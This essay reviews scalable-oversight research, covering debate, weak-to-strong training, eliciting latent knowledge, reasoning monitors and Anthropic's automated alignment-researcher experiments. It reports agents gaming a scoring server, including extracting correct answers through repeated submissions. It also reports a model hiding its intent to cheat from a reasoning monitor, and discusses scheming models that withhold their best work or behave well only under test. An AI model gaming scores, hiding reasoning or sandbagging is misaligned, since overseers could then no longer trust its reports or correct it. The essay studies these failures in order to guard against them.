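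In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. The critic clearly helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarised the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

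Models can't simply replace people as judges. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that change could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one, Gemma, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### When the system pulls further ahead

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) asked how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system. They treated oversight as a game between the two and had models of different strengths play four versions of it. They measured general ability in Elo points, as in chess. For a system 400 points above its first trusted overseer, they estimated these chances of success:

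| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect a score of about 9%, so the results in three of the games were close to those of an ordinary contest between unequal players. The weaker side did much better in Debate, which suggests that general ability gave the stronger side less of an advantage in that game. In all four games, the weaker side's chances fell as the system became stronger.

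A developer might narrow each gap by using intermediate systems. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each smaller step is safer, but all of them have to succeed. If each has a 90% chance and the outcomes are independent, five steps succeed together only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for this trade-off. Their percentages depend on the particular games and models, so they don't predict how well a person would review a 100,000-line program. The finding on backdoors is still discouraging for that reviewer, because a backdoor is the kind of flaw a hostile system might leave.

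### Teaching the judge

All these methods are meant to make better use of a judge's existing ability. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to increase that ability by teaching chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero. They searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that corresponded to strategic concepts, and kept the concepts that were new relative to human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

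Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated some of these concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at the start. The concepts weren't always easy to put into words, but the players could learn them from examples, much as Go professionals had learned from practising with programs.

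The study had four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from AlphaZero's concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. It also didn't test whether the players could judge AlphaZero's mistakes. It does show that the limit of human skill can be raised, at least for some of the best players in the world. But AlphaZero had proved its strength by winning games. If a reviewer learned to recognise secure code from an untrusted model's examples, those examples could pass on the model's blind spots or be chosen to make the reviewer overlook a flaw.

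### Does assistance improve with compute?

Compute keeps improving the systems that people want to oversee, and the online essay *The Sweet Lesson* argues that it should improve safety methods too. For instance, a longer and deeper debate should give people more confidence that training rewards honesty. The essay adds that the result must be safe in the ideal case of unlimited compute, and that experiments must check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions. A reader responded that training on human ratings also improves with compute at first, until the system over-optimises the reward model.

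The evidence so far is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the system learned to exploit it sooner, but adding another round of debate made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found that rounds after the critic's first response added nothing, although they studied single judgements, not training. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven.

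A simple formula helps to explain how assistance can improve for a while and then stall. Suppose the critic finds the flaw in the program with probability c, and the reviewer recognises a correct critique with probability r. If the reviewer would have missed the flaw without help, then

chance of catching the flaw = c × r

More compute mainly raises c. If r is 80%, raising c from 50% to 99% nearly doubles the chance of catching the flaw, from 40% to 79%, but more searching can't raise it above 80%. To exceed that limit, the critic has to produce evidence that is easier to judge, such as a working attack that steals a password, which the reviewer can run. That brings r close to 100%, and extra compute may help a great deal in finding such an attack because finding it is a search problem.

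Hard fuzzy tasks rarely allow such a demonstration. If a critic objects that a research plan asks the wrong question, the reviewer can't run anything to check. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's best guess was that his team had made slow progress on such tasks because the labelled ones don't benefit from reasoning. If a model that thinks for an hour judges a research plan no better than one that answers immediately, the extra hour doesn't make its critique more useful to the reviewer. This fits both the condition that Elasky and colleagues found and the earlier result that vastly more compute barely raised scores on HealthBench.

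Unreliable labels could hide progress too. Suppose the experts who label a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the method being tested. A method that is right 70% of the time will agree with the labels on 62% of questions, and one that is right 80% of the time will agree on 68%, so a ten-point improvement shows up as six. If the experts share a mistake with the method, a better method that avoids it can score worse. To tell this explanation apart from Leike's, researchers would need fuzzy tasks on which careful thought has been shown to help and whose labels they have good reason to trust, for example because later events settled the question.

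## What is left when even assisted people cannot judge the result?

Later events can settle a question, but sometimes only after people have had to act. Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives the example of a drug designed by an AI model that can't explain why the drug works. If the drug does damage that takes twenty years to appear, a clinical trial will end too soon to reveal it.

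The model's predictions may already include that damage. If so, the developers need to get that information out of the model. Otherwise, they need evidence from somewhere else, or they have to do without the drug.

### What the model predicts and what it reports

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a system that guards a diamond. The system chooses actions by predicting what a camera will show. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good on camera as protecting it, but the system could hardly predict the picture correctly without keeping track of the swap. *Latent knowledge* is information like this that a model uses in its predictions but doesn't report.

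The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions, using cases where people are sure of the answer. For the drug model, these could be older drugs that doctors understand well. But at least two ways of answering would get every training question right:

- A *direct translator* reports what the model predicts will happen to the patients.
- A *human simulator* reports what a doctor would conclude from the trial data.

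The two give the same answers about all the older drugs. For the new one, the translator's answer is that it causes damage in year twenty, while the simulator's answer is that it is safe, because a doctor would think so. If the doctors made any mistakes in the training answers, the simulator would score higher than the translator, since it would reproduce them.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would produce the translator regardless of how the model worked inside. They considered using AI assistants to teach people more biology, so that people could label harder cases. But training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way, so human understanding could still lag behind the model's. They also considered favouring the simplest way of answering, but that fails if the model's picture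 of biology is so large that translating it is more complicated than imitating a doctor. Favouring fast ways of answering looked more promising, though they couldn't show that it would always work. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest agent, even if every evaluation during training is correct. These are the methods that don't favour any robustly capable agent over another. The result doesn't rule out a high probability of producing an honest agent. It also doesn't cover methods that do favour some capable agents over others, which Christiano and colleagues were trying to design.

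Experiments show that people can sometimes extract what a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. With many of the techniques they tried, a language model acting as an auditor guessed the secret more often than it did with simple baselines. But the researchers could check the guesses because they had planted the secrets, and each secret was easy to put into words. When a prediction about the drug rests on thousands of interacting molecules, there is no planted answer to check against, and the basis for the prediction is hard to put into words.

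### Weak-to-strong training

Developers could also train the model on the imperfect labels that people can give, and hope that it learns to do better than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, which later researchers have adopted:

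1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is then

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − weak performance) / (ceiling − weak performance)

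Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. The large model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. The research group EleutherAI points out that a large model that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, scores 0. A large model that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

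Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with GPT-4 and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Encouraging the large model to trust its own confident answers, which raised the figure to nearly 80% |
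| Chess puzzles | Almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the next smaller one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without the labels, though a large gap remained |

The last row is the least encouraging, because a reward model's task is to predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

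A large model can outperform its supervisor because it has often learned the relevant concept already, and the labels only have to indicate which concept people mean. Wrong labels have little effect on what the model learns unless they follow a pattern, which the model can learn too. When the large model was much larger than the model supervising it, it often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

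Later studies have mostly clarified these limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the weak model's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) are among the main constraints. In the theoretical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a model trained on biased labels doesn't settle on the right answer however much data it gets. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when a model with 7 billion parameters learned from another of the same size than when it learned from one with 1.5 billion. That result is discouraging for people who want to supervise systems far more capable than they are, although in the same experiments larger student models made better use of weak labels.

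### Are people's mistakes as easy to avoid?

All these experiments rely on a small model being a reasonable substitute for a person. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why it may not be.

People may be much easier for a large model to imitate than a small model is. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Its training does much less to teach it the peculiar mistakes of a small model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but that may be because those mistakes were hard to imitate. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to human supervisors. In the drug example, a well-read model can predict very accurately what a doctor would say.

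The other reason is that the large models' training text already contained good answers, written by people, to questions about ethics or sentiment, so the weak labels only had to bring out the ability to answer them. No text describes the effects a new molecule will have after twenty years. A model might be able to work them out, but its answer would be further from anything people have written, and perhaps harder to elicit.

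Doctors who rely on three-year trials will all miss the same slow damage, so labels from more doctors won't correct the mistake. The PGR figures therefore probably overstate how well the method would work with people as supervisors. Nobody could calculate a PGR for the drug model, because finding the ceiling requires the correct answers.

### Answers that cannot all be true

People who don't know the right answer can still notice when answers contradict each other. Suppose the drug model gives a 2% chance of liver damage within five years and a 1% chance within ten. Anyone harmed within five years is also harmed within ten, so at least one figure is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

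In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied such *consistency checks* to chess programs, to forecasts by GPT-4 and to AI decisions about bail. They found contradictions in all three, even though the chess programs were far stronger than any human. One AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record, and a person needs no special skill to see that something is wrong with that.

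Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. If the model gives 1% for five years and 2% for ten, the answers are consistent even if the true figures are 10% and 20%. Christiano and colleagues considered training a model to be consistent across many cases, in the hope that telling the truth would be the easiest way to be consistent. For example, people could compare two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, and become suspicious if the model reports only the obvious case. But a model could instead learn to pass whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some such strategy always exists, though they thought it quite possible that finding it would sometimes be harder than answering honestly.

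### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but each can rule out some of the possible answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Suppose a question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. If the question is which of four organs a drug will damage, the specialists include a cardiologist and a liver specialist. For each drug, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the drug will damage that specialist's organ. Usually the specialist says no, which rules out one option.

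Let A be the system's unknown accuracy, and q the share of its answers that avoid the ruled-out option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. So

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Nobody has to know the correct answer to any of the questions to calculate this.

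The estimate needs more labels than usual because each one carries less information. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections. That is about 4 for four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 for sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%. Any error in q is also multiplied by K − 1 in the accuracy estimate. With sixteen options, if specialists' mistakes shift q by one percentage point, the accuracy estimate shifts by fifteen.

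In experiments on a set of medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an average estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from sixteen industries, they gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels, and the results varied widely between runs. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, which produced systems that beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They generated all the rejections from known answers, so the experiments don't show how reliably real specialists would give them.

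The method also requires each specialist to recognise the answer when it falls within their field, so that in principle asking all K of them would reveal it. The method therefore helps when the knowledge exists but is spread among many people. If the drug will damage the liver in twenty years and nobody can tell, the liver specialist will wrongly say no along with everyone else.

### Waiting for the outcome

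The most direct way to learn what the drug does in twenty years is to wait twenty years. The outcomes don't depend on anyone's understanding of the drug, and a model's persuasive arguments can't change them.

The rarer a harm is and the more slowly it appears, the longer it takes to detect. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and many more to show that the drug caused it. Adding patients doesn't help if the trial ends before the harm appears. Doctors gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women from the 1940s, but Arthur Herbst and colleagues did not link it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were exposed to it in the womb, until 1971.

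A delay of this length also makes outcomes nearly useless for training. Five rounds of improvement would take a century, and developers now replace their models within months. They could instead test a model on old drugs whose slow effects doctors have since discovered, giving it only the data available at the time. This would be real evidence, but the model's training text may describe the later discoveries, and good results on familiar kinds of drug might not extend to a new kind.

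Learning from outcomes also assumes that people can tolerate the bad ones. Leike mentioned training on real-world outcomes as a possible approach for the drug, but only if there were sufficient safety margins. A trial with a few thousand volunteers limits the number of people harmed. If a company sells the drug to 100 million people before the harm appears, it will be too late to protect most of them.

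Rare disasters are hard to rule out from an agent's record, even when they happen immediately after the action that causes them. Suppose an AI agent has taken 300,000 actions without a catastrophe. With 95% confidence, this rules out a rate above about one catastrophe per 100,000 actions. If the agent then takes a million actions a year, its record is still compatible with about ten catastrophes a year. The calculation also assumes that future actions resemble past ones. That assumption fails if the agent gets new powers or behaves differently when it expects people to be watching.

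### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can judge that reasoning as well as the result. Suppose the drug model writes that a compound will build up in the liver but that the trial will end before anyone notices. A reader who can't check the chemistry can still see that the model predicted harm and left it out of its report. Reading the reasoning is therefore most useful for catching deception, where the important facts are simple but missing from the final answer.

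A written record of the model's reasoning helps much less if the model can't put that reasoning into words. In Leike's example, the model can't explain its predictions at all, so an honest record would contain only the conclusion. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the model learned to hide the intention but kept cheating. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning therefore have a strong reason not to train that reasoning to look good. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that such monitoring had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra.

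Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations instead of relying on what it writes. Leike hoped this might let them read out directly which statements a model believes. They would still have to show that a pattern inside the drug model tracks what is true rather than what doctors think is true. These differ only in cases that doctors get wrong, and nobody has labels for those cases.

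### Throwing the drug away

Under Leike's rule of discarding work that comes without evidence people can check, nobody would use the drug. Such a rule could discard a lot of good work. Suppose a model designs 100 drugs and gives convincing evidence for 40. Of the other 60, 57 are safe and 3 are harmful. Discarding all 60 gives up 57 good drugs to avoid 3 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad drug does more than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. In practice, nobody would know how many of the 60 were harmful, because people can't judge these drugs. A deceptive model could also make the 3 bad drugs as harmful as possible.

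Leike calls such a loss an *alignment tax*, meaning what people give up by using AI only in ways they can trust. They would have to do the work themselves or use a less efficient method that they can check. He thought even a large tax might be acceptable for a system that does alignment research, because such a system wouldn't compete directly with less cautious ones in a market.

A drug company has competitors. If it discards its 60 unexplained drugs and a rival sells similar ones, the rival earns the income for years before any harm appears. Patients with no other treatment will want the drugs too. Christiano and colleagues had this pressure in mind when they looked for a method that needs only slightly more compute than training an untrustworthy model. They feared that if plans nobody understands work very well, someone will use them despite the risk. Discarding unjustified work therefore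 protects people only if most developers do it, which may take regulation or an agreement between them.

### Generalisation that nobody checks

A developer who is unwilling to discard the drug may decide to trust the model because it has done well on everything that people could check. Leike thought developers should try hard not to rely on generalisation without a better reason than that it seems to work. He accepted that AI systems often generalise impressively. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in foreign languages, though it was trained mostly in English. But once developers stop evaluating what a system does, he wrote, they are "flying blind", with no way of knowing whether it still generalises well, "potentially until it’s far too late".

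He made an exception for cases where people could have checked any of the work. If they rate a random 1% of a system's tasks, a reward model can rate the other 99%, because the sample is representative and would reveal a widespread problem. He wanted this to continue after release, so that there is always some chance that people will evaluate what a highly capable system does. Sampling drugs at random doesn't help in the same way if people can't judge the drugs in the sample.

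*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) shows how generalisation can fail when conditions change. In an image-recognition experiment, a weak model labelled pictures that distortions such as blur had made different from those it had learned on, and a stronger model trained on the labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the stronger model did worse than the weak one. The researchers could see this because they had the correct labels. Someone with only the weak labels might have assumed that the stronger model was better.

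*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes relying on generalisation deliberately. During training, the model learns how its answers should change with the quality of the judge. When people later use it, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal judge. For the drug model, the training might include ratings from students, general practitioners and leading toxicologists. Developers could test this by leaving out the toxicologists' ratings and seeing whether the model predicts them from the others. If it does, that is evidence that it can generalise from weaker human judges to the best ones. But developers would have no ratings to test the further step to a judge who can foresee the drug's effects in twenty years.

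## Can alignment research be delegated to AI if people must judge it?

Researchers who don't know how to oversee a very capable system could use AI to help them find out. The plan is to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as people are, and run many copies of it to work out how to oversee the next, more capable systems. People would spend their time evaluating what the copies produce.

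In 2022 Leike called such a system a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two arguments for building one in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). One is that it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build this first. The other is that it would save time. If AI speeds up making systems more capable while safety work depends on a small number of human researchers, those researchers may not finish before their answers are needed.

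### Why people might be able to follow the work

Leike argued in 2022 for delegating alignment research to AI, based on his estimate that reviewing a conference paper takes far less work than writing one. If so, people could supervise much more research than they could carry out.

In January 2026 he also argued, in *Alignment is not solved*, that the AI researcher only has to be as good as people at alignment research, and trustworthy enough for people to trust it more than themselves. He reasoned that people will understand what a researcher at their own level is doing, because "it's our domain of expertise after all", and that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, so can a system at their level.

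Leike thought such a system was close. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour, and it had passed the team's research brainstorming interview. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

His argument addresses reviewers' limited skill but not their limited time. If a thousand copies each finish a paper every week, and each paper takes 12 hours to review, as Leike estimated, checking them all would occupy 300 people full time. Leike suggested letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. People would then read far fewer papers, but they would depend on the filter.

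### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics or, if they can't, look into the authors' reputations and how the publisher checked the book. Most real judgements combine the two. A manager's code review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer deliberately hid, which is good enough if the manager has reason to believe the programmer is honest.

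People who judge a colleague's paper usually assume that the colleague was trying to do good research. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system whose training may have rewarded it for impressing them, so they have to examine its output more strictly. This complicates Leike's claim that people can follow a researcher at their own level.

When people can't judge work directly, process evaluation can partly compensate. If people can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the second. Success on the second is some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. They can also examine the model's reasoning and internal activations. Carlsmith warns that none of this is reliable if the model is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly works towards goals of its own, because it could behave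 well in the tests. A scheming model could also hold back its best research, and people wouldn't discover this by checking the research it did hand over.

How much people have to rely on the process depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a measure improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
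| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe |

The categories describe how people can check an idea, not how original it is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith would count it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of reaching agreement in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

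### Nine agents and a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The goal was to raise a numerical score, the performance gap recovered (PGR).

Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum and a place to exchange code. They could submit a trained model's answers to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the strong model's internals, and chose its own experiments from there. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and its weak teacher had 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

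Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Within five days, the agents reached 0.97, almost the level of a model trained on correct labels. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' total.

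Some of the agents' ideas were neither new nor complicated. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' technical report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describes a method that trained the strong model first on the labels its teacher was most confident about and then on all of them. It reached 0.68. A more unusual method kept only the examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model grouped similar examples internally, and reached 0.75. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, which supports Leike's view of research at this level.

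The best method also worked on two tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematical answers and 0.47 for judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from Sonnet 4, and note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were working with.

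The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so the strong model could ignore its teacher.
- On code, they ran the programs to see which worked.
- They trained the same model with many random starting points, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time.

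The last trick works because the score is exact. If a test has 1,000 questions and changing one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, the new answer is correct. The agents picked the five questions they were least sure about and found the answers this way. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they fixed the test, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

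The experiment illustrates well the first step in the argument about human evaluation. A computer could calculate the score, Anthropic paid for a lot of search, and the agents far exceeded the human result. The experiment also shows a system exploiting a proxy score.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about tasks where the only score is a person's judgement. The server could calculate the PGR only because Anthropic had the correct labels. The agents never saw those labels, but they used the scores to decide which methods to keep, and people supervising a superhuman system would have no server to provide such scores. For this reason, one reader of Leike's post objected to his claim that PGR makes progress on the problem measurable, arguing that the number is easy to compute but doesn't reflect the hard part.

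Anthropic says it chose an unusually suitable problem and that most alignment problems are less neat. It expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train AI researchers to judge tasks without clear scores. But people would first need to know that a method that worked on problems with known answers also works when the answers are unknown.

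### Ten failures with benchmarks

The next experiment used harder and more varied scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

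Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by exploiting one weak benchmark. The researchers also kept another benchmark secret and tested the best methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool.

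For all ten problems, the top method improved the model on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri tests. This is stronger evidence of real improvement than the April experiment, because these tests differed from the ones the agents had optimised for.

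Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems these people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Anthropic's summary also reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

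Agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. People still chose and checked the benchmarks, so they set the goal even when they didn't suggest a method.

The methods that improved safety may also have made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but the check reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop on its own could have been chance, but if the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities, but the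 check cannot establish that.

A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and no confirmed case became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

In a final trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more promising than the failure on Sonnet 4 in April, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also optimised the Petri score directly, so the score was no longer an independent test.

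Another version of the study, the more narrowly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agents need a benchmark to improve on, and nobody has a benchmark for failures that no one has noticed yet.

### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on questions without a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate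 funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed people only for practical matters, such as a bug in the software they ran on. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 11 collaborators for predictions, and 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

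The agents' research decisions were much weaker. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model that didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their model budget. Extra compute helps a search when there is a way to tell which attempts are better, and the agents were poor at judging this themselves.

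Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee, and in about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The referee raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the model may be better at judging research than at producing it, and that developers might use this gap for training. But both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

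The experts could tell that the papers were bad, so human evaluation wasn't what held these agents back. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because the evaluation required such experts and days of their time. Leike's figure of 12 hours per paper may therefore be too low for research that people intend to rely on.

The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, so the problems are less likely to be specific to one model or its software. More capable models have since appeared, and two papers can't show how long the weakness will last.

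### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith is hopeful mainly because researchers could automate experimental work first and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Experiments on AI models have some advantages over experiments in biology or physics, since researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat an experiment at computer speed. Many AI systems working as researchers could use such experiments to find out which kinds of assistance improve human judgement.

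For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could try to reach those results with the model's help, and specialists would know whether the physicists succeeded. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with assistance. To test judgements about the future, they could ask a model trained only on older data about events that have since happened.

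He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first good AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that they can't test. But someone would still have to judge from many kinds of evidence whether the system is safe, which is partly conceptual work. The rejected papers also suggest that normal science was harder to automate in mid-2026 than benchmark successes might imply.

Carlsmith also finds some comfort in other fields. Companies want AI to design products, plan business strategies and cure cancer. This work is hard to evaluate too, so they have strong commercial reasons to develop better evaluation methods, which alignment researchers could borrow. He adds that these methods may come too late, and that people may not get a second attempt if they misjudge the safety of a powerful system.

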